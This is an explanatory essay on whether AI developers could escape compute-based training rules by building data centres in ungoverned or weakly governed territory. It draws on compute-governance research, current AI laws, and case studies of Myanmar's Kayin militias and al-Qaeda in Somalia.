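# Ungoverned compute havens: AI training in places where governments cannot enforce rules

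## Compute, training runs and the rules that depend on them

A compute haven is a place where a developer could do a large AI training run without any government enforcing rules on it. Software and ideas cross borders easily, so many proposals for controlling the most capable AI systems focus instead on large data centres full of specialised chips, which a regulator can find and visit. This raises the question of whether a developer could avoid the rules by building a data centre where no government enforces them.

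An AI developer trying to escape government rules might go to what political scientists call ungoverned territory, where the state is absent or cannot or will not perform its functions. It might also choose a platform at sea, or a country with a working police force but a government unwilling to regulate much. Nobody has publicly documented a frontier training run (one that produces a model near the limit of current ability) in ungoverned territory. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from other activities, such as cryptocurrency mining and terrorism, whose organisers have settled beyond a government's reach. How much a developer would gain from doing the same depends on how companies build AI models and which rules apply to that work today.

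### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer gives the model a piece of data, such as the start of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. The whole process, called a training run, takes weeks or months and produces a file of weights that anyone who has it can copy.

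Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI development, alongside the skilled people who combine them. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. These chips descend from graphics processors, which were designed to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once. Training consists largely of the same sort of calculation, and researchers' switch to graphics processors around 2010 to 2012 began the current era of AI. For a large training run, engineers connect thousands of chips to work as a single machine. They usually keep the chips in one place because traffic between distant sites slows the work.

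The usual measure of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip. Writers on AI law often mix the two up.) A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make a guess and four to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

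The same total can be worked out from the hardware. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training, but might reach only 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days for 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips more than nine months. Both totals are legal thresholds above which duties begin.

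According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covered only the largest runs when legislators set it will soon also cover runs that are not among the largest of their time.

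### Why compute looks governable

The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware, known as compute governance, comes from Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, research institutes and universities. They credit Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. Their argument rests on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and the product of a concentrated supply chain. The UN board repeated all four in 2025. Some of the properties have held up better than others, and they differ in how much they matter for a haven.

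Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply. This helps an observer find a data centre, but it helps much less with learning what the data centre is doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. One remedy would be chips that can prove to an outsider what work they have done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported that experts disagreed widely about this. Some expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. Even after a government has found a site in territory held by a militia, it still has to get an inspector inside.

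Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to hand them over, which nobody can do with an algorithm that is already public. The seller's control is strongest at the point of sale and weakens once the chips have left. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Whatever investigators conclude, Nvidia had strong legal reasons to know where its chips went.

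Compute is also quantifiable. An operator can count and report chips, hours and operations, which makes a numerical threshold possible. Legislators use that number as a proxy for what the finished model can do, but the relationship between the two changes over time. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of their own approach, because better methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. They add that some narrow systems may be dangerous at a small scale. They still recommend leaving small-scale compute out of governance entirely, so a haven would matter mainly for industrial-scale training runs.

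The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, has held up best. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. A handful of firms design them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Of the four properties, this one probably causes the most difficulty for a haven. No militia or unrecognised government makes such chips, so anyone who builds in its territory must import them through countries with recognised governments.

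Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which is a fairly low standard. They do not claim that these properties of compute amount to a working system of control. They describe possible mechanisms, such as an international registry of chips and hardware that a regulator could restrict remotely, but say they disagree about which would be desirable. They also expect controls to create incentives for evasion.

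### Rules in force and rules proposed

The European Union has the clearest rule tied to the size of a training run. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and gives the model's provider stricter duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The delay that companies won in the same year applies to other parts of the Act, including the rules on high-risk uses of AI, which now apply from December 2, 2027 (European Commission,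 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*). The Commission may not have enough staff to enforce the rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030.

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the terms repeatedly. These controls depend on the type of chip, its destination and its buyer, not on the size of a training run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of freely downloadable models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the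 weights once they publish them. The department can also apply the same legal powers to models and companies, and in June 2026 it used them to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

The United States also had a compute threshold until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Under Trump's own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

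The rules have been firmer in practice than in the text. OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 models to a limited preview at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers the later approval of a broad launch the point at which government approval became formal practice. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

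California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The bills before Congress would go further still, though none had become law by early December 2026:

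- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would cover any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later substantial modifications. That is the July version, set out in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws.
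- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of these three. It would also let the government set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", wording broad enough to include compute. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
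- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September, as reported by Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

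### The place, the chips and the company

All the binding rules assume that some government can inspect or punish somebody along the chain from chip factory to finished model. They differ in whether the government acts on the place, the chips or the company. The host state, where the data centre stands, can send inspectors, cut the electricity or seize the equipment. A government can act on the chips if it has authority over the firms that design, make or sell them. The home state, where the developer is based, can fine the company and prosecute its managers, and any state where the company sells can threaten its revenue.

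Almost none of the laws just described depend mainly on where the computers are. Export controls restrict the chips. The EU's rules, the American pre-release scheme, the state laws and the bills apply to the company, and the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds count operations wherever the machines are. An American developer that moved a training run to a territory without a functioning state would avoid inspection by a host government. It would still need permission to export the chips, and the Commission could still fine it for a model it sold in Europe. The territory would become a real haven only if controls on the chips and the company also failed.

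This makes lawless data centres less alarming than they first seem, but it also widens the problem, because a developer can escape a particular regulator without owning a building in a war zone. The UN board notes that developers could rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which would defeat checks based on where chips are or where a supplier shipped them. Bernabei and colleagues argue that a full international regime would need the support of foreign companies and governments, several of which have AI industries of their own to protect. They cite a French government commission that saw Biden's order as a way of reinforcing American dominance. A state with its own AI industry to protect can enforce rules on its territory but lacks a reason to do so.

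A second gap is timing, because a rule that takes effect when a company sells or releases a model does little about a developer that trains one and keeps it for its own use. The EU's duties attach to models on the European market, and the American scheme begins shortly before release. FRONTIER in its July form and the SAFE AI draft both extend to internal use, which would narrow the gap for companies that American courts can reach. Even then, enforcement would target the company. If a developer ignored an order to stop, the Secretary of Commerce could seek $10 million a day from it, and perhaps a criminal conviction, but the chips could keep running. Switching them off would require outside intervention or the cooperation of whoever controls the territory, which is why some treaty proposals include inspections and penalties for states that refuse inspection.

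## How parts of a country escape its government's control

A government can have legal authority over territory and still be unable to collect taxes, make arrests or inspect buildings there. Political scientists have several names for this condition, which cover places as different as a valley controlled by a militia, an unrecognised republic with its own ministries, and a poor country with too few inspectors. The type of place would affect what a developer could gain there and who would have power over its data centre.

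### What a state is and what it controls

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he defined a state by its means rather than its aims, as a group of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Armed guards at a data centre, for example, normally work under the state's licence. If a militia holds the area, the guards need the militia's permission instead, and the government does not meet Weber's definition there, even if it is recognised and maps show the area as its territory.

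A monopoly on force does not tell a government what is happening inside a data centre. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated two kinds of state power that people often run together. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example of despotic power is a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded, provided that the person is at hand. Once people were out of her sight, she had difficulty getting at them. A modern democracy has little despotic power, but it can tax incomes at source, store information about everybody and enforce a decision within the day almost anywhere. The two kinds of power combine into four types of state:

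| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (today's capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Enforcing rules on compute depends mostly on infrastructural power. To apply a threshold of 10^26 operations, a government needs officials who can find the building, read its records and recognise a false answer. A ruler with soldiers and no such officials could shut the site down but not regulate it. Mann also lists techniques that have helped states extend their reach, including a division of labour, literacy, coinage and fast communications. He adds that none is specific to the state, so an armed group can use them too.

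International law largely ignores these differences in capacity. *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* (Jackson, 1987) described many of the countries that emerged from decolonisation, particularly in Africa, as "quasi-states" that were independent largely by international courtesy. They had negative sovereignty, an external right to self-determination, but little positive sovereignty, the internal capacity to govern. *States and Quasi-States* (Jackson, 1990) described the world since 1945 as having one formal category of sovereign state, with the same external rights for all. Foreign governments therefore do not gain a right to send inspectors into a compute haven just because the recognised government has lost control there.

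The word "quasi-state" has caused some confusion. *Deviantní podoby státnosti*, Piknerová's review of the terminology, contrasts Jackson's usage with that of Pål Kolstø, who applies the word to territories that have many attributes of a state but lack recognition. "De facto state" is a clearer name for these territories. Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia, and Transnistria, which broke away from Moldova, both govern themselves, although most countries do not recognise them.

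The political scientist Stephen Krasner split sovereignty into parts that a country can have separately. Krasner and Risse (2014) use three of them in *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood*. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, with the right to sign treaties and join international organisations. Westphalian sovereignty means that outsiders do not determine the country's system of government. Domestic sovereignty is the government's effective control within its borders. Almost every state, including failed ones, has international legal sovereignty, but only a small percentage have full domestic sovereignty.

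Krasner and Risse call a shortfall in domestic sovereignty "limited statehood". It exists wherever the central government cannot implement and enforce its decisions, lacks a legitimate monopoly over the means of violence, or both. The shortfall may affect a territory, such as Brazil's Amazon region or north-east Kenya, or a policy area, such as the environmental laws that many developing countries pass but never implement. *Conceptual Framework* (Börzel and Risse, 2018) adds that it may affect only part of the population or last only a short time, and counts New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina as an example.

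Limited statehood in a field of policy would be easy to overlook in the case of AI. A government might control all of its territory but have nobody who could tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. A developer trying to avoid rules on training might find such a country nearly as convenient as an ungoverned one.

This definition deliberately leaves out what a state does for its citizens. Börzel and Risse criticise a 2015 OECD report that used economic growth, schooling and health to decide which states were fragile, and then found that fragile states lag behind on development goals. This reasoning is circular, because if poor schools are part of the definition of a failed state, nobody can test whether state failure causes poor schools.

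Limited statehood is also very common. Krasner and Risse report an index that combines failures of state authority, the share of a country affected by fighting, and the ability to raise taxes. States that score 0.9 or more count as consolidated, and those at 0.4 or below as failed or failing. The great majority fall in between. Risse and Stollenwerk (2018), in *Limited Statehood Does Not Equal Civil War*, call areas of limited statehood the global default and note that only a small fraction of them are at war. By then, Somaliland and Puntland, two parts of Somalia, had been fairly peaceful for two decades. A developer looking for weak enforcement could therefore find many places outside failed states, and these are often more peaceful.

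National scores don't show which parts of a country its government controls. In 1993 the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell proposed a map that would, which Boone (2012) quotes at length in *Territorial Politics and the Reach of the State*. He coloured areas blue where the bureaucracy and the law work reasonably well, green where they work in part, and brown where the state is almost or wholly absent. His brown areas included highland Peru and north-west Argentina, both in countries with functioning capitals. People in brown areas still live under someone's power, usually that of a landowner, a boss or a patron.

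### RAND's definition and markers

*Ungoverned Territories*, a 2007 study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, is the most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into a checklist. It defines a territory as ungoverned where the state is "absent, unable, or unwilling to perform its functions", and places such territories along a continuum. The mild end covers healthy states that have lost control of one area or function, such as a stretch of border that illegal migrants cross easily. The far end covers failed states, whose governments cannot keep order beyond the major cities and sometimes not even there.

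RAND's markers of an ungoverned territory include:

- Few state institutions. Police may operate only in the main cities, and people elsewhere take their disputes to warlords, mullahs or tribal leaders. Roads are often poor.
- Low compliance with the law. Residents smuggle, avoid taxes or extract minerals illegally with little fear of arrest. Low compliance is not quite the same as weak enforcement, because people also obey laws that they consider legitimate, but RAND concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.
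- Corruption and a large informal economy. Officials earn little and have relatives and subordinates to support. In some places criminals and state employees are the same people.
- Armed groups outside the state's control, which RAND treats as a primary indicator. Criminal networks and widespread private ownership of weapons also count.
- Open borders. Almost all the territories that RAND studied lie along a frontier, far from the capital. In island states such as the Philippines, the frontier is the sea.
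- Outside interference, as when Rwandan troops entered eastern Congo.

Angel Rabasa of RAND, the study's lead author, told Congress in 2008 that a government can overcome a weak presence, bad roads or corruption more easily than people's refusal to accept it as legitimate. His examples of such refusal included the Pashtun tribes on Pakistan's Afghan border and the Muslim inhabitants of Mindanao in the Philippines, who have both resisted outside rule since colonial times.

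RAND scored eight regions from 1 to 3 on each marker. Those with strong armed groups also had weak border control, which led RAND to suggest that borders are a key variable. This is weak evidence of causation, because RAND chose regions that experts already saw as potential terrorist sanctuaries and included no well-governed borderlands for comparison. Some of the data are also poor. A UN survey estimated that Yemen had about 40 weapons per 100 people, or fewer than eight million in total, while its interior ministry estimated 50 million.

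The RAND study gives three reasons why governance may be missing. In contested territories, such as Chechnya or parts of Colombia, local forces fight the government for control. Where governance is incomplete, as along the border between Mexico and Guatemala, the government wants to rule but lacks the money and competent staff. Where governance is abdicated, the government has decided that ruling the area is not worth the trouble, or feels little affinity with the people who live there. Saudi Arabia, for example, leaves some border security to local tribes. These categories can overlap, and the study uses the North Caucasus as an example of both incomplete and abdicated governance.

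Why a government lacks control of an area affects what a foreign government could do about an illicit data centre there. A host government with too few staff might welcome help with an inspection. One that had given up governing the area would need an incentive to act, and one that was losing a war would have to retake the territory before anyone could inspect the site.

### How control is lost or never gained

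Geographers and economists, including Jeffrey Herbst in his work on Africa, start with distance and terrain, because remote land is expensive to rule. Boone summarises their prediction that a government will hold back from governing an area that is hard to reach, has few people and offers little to exploit. If all three conditions hold and no rebellion threatens the capital, staying away is a sensible choice. French colonial officials openly made this calculation when they divided the continent into *l'Afrique utile* (useful Africa), which they thought worth administering, and *l'Afrique inutile* (useless Africa), which cost more to run than it produced.

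The state is absent from such places because nobody built it, not because it collapsed. RAND notes that where the administration is weak, limited infrastructure can make matters worse, since rebels can use the same airstrips and telephones as officials.

However, geography leaves much unexplained. Boone argues that uneven control often results from state-building, and calls it "unevenness by design". Rulers decide which regions to incorporate, which to leave alone and which to abandon, and they bargain with the people who already hold power there. Typically, a chief or commander may tax, judge and police his own district as long as he stays loyal to the capital. Börzel and Risse describe "cunning" states, where elites go further and deliberately keep institutions weak because they profit from the weakness.

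Governments have to maintain these bargains. In much of Africa, economic crisis and market reforms from the mid-1980s left governments with less money to share out, and regional conflicts revived. Boone accepts that the loss of patronage largely explains these conflicts, but says it does not explain where countries split. She argues that the conflicts followed lines the state itself had drawn earlier through regional administration, ethnic entitlements and land rules. In the worst cases, countries broke up into areas under separate warlords.

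An armed group that wants to last needs an income. It can trade a commodity, as the Revolutionary United Front did with diamonds in Sierra Leone, or it can protect and tax other people's trade. The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army in Colombia, preferred to tax the cocaine business and drew about half its income from it. According to RAND, an unchecked group uses such money to recruit and expand, and pushes out whatever state institutions remain. Residents who must pay the group come to see the government as irrelevant. Border areas suit groups that live off trade because goods have to cross the border somewhere.

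Occasionally a foreign patron state protects and supplies a territory that it does not formally own, so that the recognised government cannot retake it. Russia does this in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it recognised as independent after its 2008 war with Georgia, and it keeps troops in Transnistria, in Moldova. Börzel and Risse list the frozen conflicts in Georgia and Moldova among cases that have lasted too long to count as temporary accidents.

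RAND found outside interference unimportant in most of the eight regions it studied, but none of them was a de facto state protected by a patron, so the finding has little bearing on places like Abkhazia. A de facto state can do without such a patron. Somaliland has none, and in 2018 Börzel and Risse credited its government with almost complete domestic sovereignty. A patron would protect a developer from the recognised government, but the developer would then have to answer to the patron as well as to the de facto state. Other countries can also put pressure on the patron through its embassies, trade and treaties, because it is itself a recognised state.

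### How militias came to hold the Kayin border

Kayin State, in south-eastern Myanmar, went through most of these steps. It runs along the Thai border, and the forested Dawna Range separates much of the border area from the lowlands, where the government has always been strongest. British officials ruled most of the country's hill areas separately from the lowlands and administered them lightly.

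Myanmar, then Burma, became independent in January 1948. A year later the Karen National Union (KNU), which wanted a separate state for the Karen people, went to war with the new government. KNU fighters held Insein, on the edge of the capital, for several months in 1949. Over the following decades the army drove the KNU back to the eastern hills. The terrain there helped the KNU, and until the mid-1980s the army usually attacked in the dry season and withdrew when the rains came. From the 1960s the army also tried to cut the rebels off from food, money, information and recruits, largely by forcing villagers to move, which emptied the land without bringing it under civil administration.

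The KNU meanwhile found an income by taxing smuggled goods. After General Ne Win took power in 1962, his government nationalised much of the economy, and ordinary goods ran short. Smugglers brought them in from Thailand and took cattle, timber and minerals out, and the KNU taxed this trade at gates along the border. The money helped to pay for an army and for departments that ran courts, schools, clinics and forests. In RAND's terms this was contested governance, because a rebel administration governed in place of the state.

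The present militias grew out of a split in the KNU. In December 1994 Buddhist soldiers who resented its mostly Christian leadership broke away and formed the Democratic Karen Buddhist Army. The government's army backed them, and in January 1995 the two forces captured the KNU's headquarters at Manerplaw. In return, the army left the new group's commanders to run their own areas, where they taxed traffic, cut timber and went into business. The government had gained an ally on the border but still had little administration of its own there.

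In 2009 the military government tried to bring allied and ceasefire groups under its command by telling them to become Border Guard Forces, with army pay and some army officers in each battalion. Most of the Democratic Karen Buddhist Army agreed in 2010, and Saw Chit Thu became the leading commander of the new force. The change formally restored the state's monopoly on force, but the commanders kept their land, checkpoints and businesses, now with official approval.

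The arrangement loosened after the army's coup in 2021 set off a much wider civil war. Early in 2024 Saw Chit Thu's militia distanced itself from the army and renamed itself the Karen National Army. That April, opponents of the military government overran the army's positions around Myawaddy, the main trading town on the border. The army returned to the town within weeks, with the militia's help. Myawaddy had legally belonged to the same country since 1948, but by 2024 the government could hardly hold it without a militia's consent.

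Thailand tolerated the KNU for decades as a buffer on its border, and the border towns rely heavily on Thai goods. But unlike territories backed by Russia, Kayin has no outside power committed to defending it, and its militias have had to keep making deals with the armies around them. Scam compounds later grew up in the area, largely on land the militias controlled.

### "Ungoverned" territory usually has a government

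Many scholars say it is wrong to call such places "ungoverned". A Cato Institute paper argues that they "exist under authorities other than formal states" and persist because absorbing them would bring the central government few benefits and possibly high costs. Anne Clunan and Harold Trinkunas made a similar case in a 2010 book titled *Ungoverned Spaces*. Ken Menkhaus, who studied Somalia after its central government collapsed in 1991, described clan elders, traders and Islamic courts keeping a fair amount of local order. Research on rebel government has found such order during wars too. In Colombia, Ana Arjona found that armed groups which expected to stay in a place tended to set up rules and taxes, while groups that planned less far ahead were more likely to leave disorder.

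RAND had conceded much of this. Its study says that Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka built institutions "often better organized than those of the formal government", and that "ungoverned" means only outside the control of the nominally sovereign government. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "ungoverned", but it has practical consequences, because an official who thinks nobody governs an area will not ask who collects taxes there. Risse and Stollenwerk warn that outsiders who concentrate on building up the central state may strengthen institutions that prey on the population.

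The critics also have evidence that public services can survive where the state is weak. Krasner and Risse report that, outside fully consolidated states, the relationship between a state's strength and the services its people receive is surprisingly weak. In the early 2000s, an international vaccine alliance immunised about half of Sierra Leone's children during a civil war.

Krasner and Risse find that outside efforts succeed when local people consider them legitimate, the task is simple, and the institutions and money are adequate. Vaccination is simple in this sense, since it can take a single intervention by one organisation. The findings are less encouraging for AI rules, because checking a training run would probably take repeated visits, specialist staff and steady cooperation from whoever controls the road to the site.

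Local rules also seldom create international obligations. A militia can punish theft, settle a land dispute and protect a paying investor without being a party to any agreement about AI. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 lists the capacity to enter into relations with other states among its criteria for statehood, and Börzel and Risse read this as a capacity to fulfil treaty obligations. They add that international recognition now distinguishes a state from a territory that warlords or rebels effectively control. Myanmar's government could sign a treaty on data-centre inspections but might be unable to carry it out in Kayin. The militia there could let inspectors in, but it would have no say in the treaty and little reason to cooperate.

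The laws of war still bind armed groups as well as governments, and dozens of groups have signed pledges against landmines with Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. The pledges show that an armed group can accept an outside standard when it wants respectability or has little use for the weapon. A group would find it harder to give up a data centre whose income paid its wages.

A recognised government can also invite others to enforce rules on its behalf. The Solomon Islands did this in 2003, when it handed policing to a mission led by Australia and New Zealand. A government keeps legal sovereignty over land a militia controls, so in principle it could invite a force there too, but that force would still have to get past the militia.

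### What a local ruler could do with a data centre

A developer that moved to such a place would escape regulators but depend on whichever armed group controlled the area. It could not move the data centre, and the power lines, fuel and spare parts would have to pass through land that somebody controls. A commander who already taxes timber and trucks could easily tax a data centre too. If the developer thought the tax was too high, it would have no independent court to appeal to.

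Arjona's work suggests that a commander who expects to hold the district for ten years has reason to take a regular share and keep the site working, while one who expects to lose it next year does better by taking everything he can carry. Even if he couldn't train a model with the chips, he could try to sell them or hold the site for ransom.

A militia leader could also betray the developer if the recognised government, a neighbour or a distant power offered him money, an amnesty or political support in exchange for access to the building. The Kayin militia's leaders, for example, broke with the KNU in 1994, began wearing the army's badge in 2010 and distanced themselves from the army in 2024. A developer would need the site to stay safe through several training runs to recover its costs. A de facto state with a patron would probably be more reliable, but the patron could also trade away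 access to the building.

Governments leave remote districts alone partly because there is so little of value in them. Thousands of AI chips and a large power supply would give the government, and every rival militia within reach, a reason to take control of the district. The developer could try to hire enough fighters to hold the district itself, but it would then be another armed group on the border and would have to defend its supply road.

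## Which ungoverned places outside groups use as bases

Researchers have studied why terrorist groups settle in places that a government does not control, and most of the detailed evidence suggests that outsiders do better in a country with a weak government than in one with none. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States from Afghanistan in 2001, however, many officials came to think of failed states as natural homes for such groups. *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon 2014) quotes Barack Obama's remark of March 2013 that extremists "thrive in failed states". If this were generally true, a developer looking for a compute haven might also do best where the state had collapsed altogether.

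RAND notes that most insurgents, such as the Moro rebels in Mindanao, fight where they come from rather than choosing a location. Its study is mainly about international jihadists, who can choose a base. They are the closer comparison for an AI developer, which would arrive from elsewhere with its own money, staff and equipment.

### Four things that attract an outside group

Attracting outside groups takes more than a weak government. The Dutch research centre CCSS (2005) identified 41 "terrorist black holes" around the world between 2000 and 2005, and attributed them to the combination of a government without control and some local advantage for the group. RAND makes a similar distinction and names four such advantages.

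The first is infrastructure. A group needs communications, a bank or informal network that can transfer money, and transport to cities and targets. Pakistan's tribal areas, where RAND suspected al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding, had few paved roads, but a traveller could reach the Afghan border from Pakistan's cities by train, bus or minivan. RAND also counts closeness to targets as infrastructure. Somalia was more useful to jihadists than an equally lawless place far from any targets, because it borders Kenya, which has embassies, Western businesses and tourists.

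Groups without rich donors also need a local income. RAND lists sources of income for six regions, and drugs are a source in five. Other sources include piracy in the seas around Mindanao and Sulawesi, and kidnapping in Colombia and the North Caucasus.

A favourable local population can give outside groups shelter and recruits. The Pashtun code of conduct, Pashtunwali, requires hosts to protect anyone who asks for refuge and never surrender them to an enemy. Western intelligence analysts believed that this code influenced where the Taliban and al-Qaeda went after the battle of Tora Bora in late 2001. Many foreign fighters had also married into local clans. In the southern Philippines, jihadists found refuge only in poor outlying provinces and small islands, because the more urban, largely Christian parts of Mindanao gave them little support.

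RAND's last factor is invisibility, meaning a group's ability to escape notice without elaborate precautions. A foreigner may go unnoticed in a village where everyone looks and speaks as he does, or in a large, mixed city where nobody stands out. Lack of official attention also helps. Outsiders learned of a jihadist training camp in Poso, a remote part of Sulawesi in Indonesia, only through documents that surfaced after the arrest of an al-Qaeda cell in Spain in 2001.

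A government cannot easily watch an area without roads or telephones, but a group there cannot easily move money, talk to its members or reach a city. RAND concluded that completely ungoverned territories without these basic assets "would hold little appeal" for a terrorist group. It did not identify the best balance between infrastructure and invisibility, and thought this might depend on the sanctuary and the target. The purpose of the base also matters, since a remote valley may be good enough for training recruits and storing weapons but useless for launching attacks.

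West Africa shows how much local advantages matter and how quickly they can change. RAND found less state presence there than in the other regions it studied, but few signs that international jihadists were recruiting, perhaps because Sufi traditions made the population unreceptive. It warned that this might not last. By 2020 the jihadist movement was growing in West Africa, especially in the western Sahel, according to Critical Threats, a research project of the American Enterprise Institute. States there were already weak, so weakness alone cannot explain why the movement grew when it did.

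### Al-Qaeda's costs in Somalia

Somalia in the early 1990s had no central government, plenty of weapons and a poor Muslim population. Al-Qaeda's leaders, then in Sudan, expected a cheap base and many recruits. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, a 2007 study from the US military academy at West Point, reconstructs what happened from 27 captured documents, most of them about the years 1992 to 1994.

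In January 1993 Mohammed Atef, a senior commander also known as Abu Hafs, picked a team to look for a replacement for Afghanistan. Twelve experienced members left Pakistan in February, travelled through Nairobi in groups of two or three, and set up training camps with a Somali Islamist group, al-Ittihad al-Islami. Two camps were in the Somali towns of Lu'uq and Bosaso, and a third was in the Ogaden, a Somali-speaking region of Ethiopia. The team had more setbacks than successes over about 18 months.

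Transport was one reason. It cost $150 to get one person from Nairobi to Lu'uq over bad roads, and eight Arabs travelling through the Ogaden needed 80 local men to guard them. One operative suggested that the group buy a boat instead, but said it would have to train its own sailor because it could not trust the local ones. Areas more suitable for camps were also more remote, which made it harder to feed the recruits. One commander estimated that running his camp for three months would cost at least $130,000, excluding administration, propaganda and payments to the local tribe.

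Those payments bought little loyalty. Clan leaders took al-Qaeda's money, but most worried more about rival clans than about the American and UN troops al-Qaeda wanted them to fight. Al-Qaeda also lost money to bandits and extortion. Few Somalis joined, because doing so meant giving up their clan's protection for a foreign organisation that might soon leave, and because most Somalis followed Sufi Islam, not al-Qaeda's stricter Salafi form. The Combating Terrorism Center compares these problems to a tax on every operation. After visiting Lu'uq, Abu Hafs advised his superiors to hold the courses in Khartoum, Sudan's capital, where they would be safer and cheaper.

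Because no Somali government controlled the ground, the area was also open to attack by foreign militaries. Ethiopian forces crushed al-Ittihad's bases around Lu'uq in raids between August 1996 and January 1997. In January 2007 American aircraft attacked the area around Ras Kamboni, on the southern coast, to try to kill al-Qaeda members hiding there.

Ras Kamboni was also the site of al-Qaeda's one lasting success in Somalia. The group's men kept robbers out of the fishing town and guarded its well, and local fishermen asked them to stay and govern. They succeeded there by providing the order that the state had not, but this meant doing the job of a government, which the group had not come to Somalia to do.

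The documents are only a small part of what al-Qaeda's people wrote at the time. Many are damaged or hard to read, and the Combating Terrorism Center warns that some writers exaggerated their achievements or misunderstood Somali politics. Exaggeration is less of a problem for the study's main finding, because men who wanted to impress their superiors had little reason to invent failures, although they had reason to inflate their expenses. The period was also unusual because large foreign forces were in Somalia from December 1992 until March 1995, which probably made the country more dangerous for al-Qaeda than a collapsed state without foreign intervention would be.

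### Weak states and collapsed states

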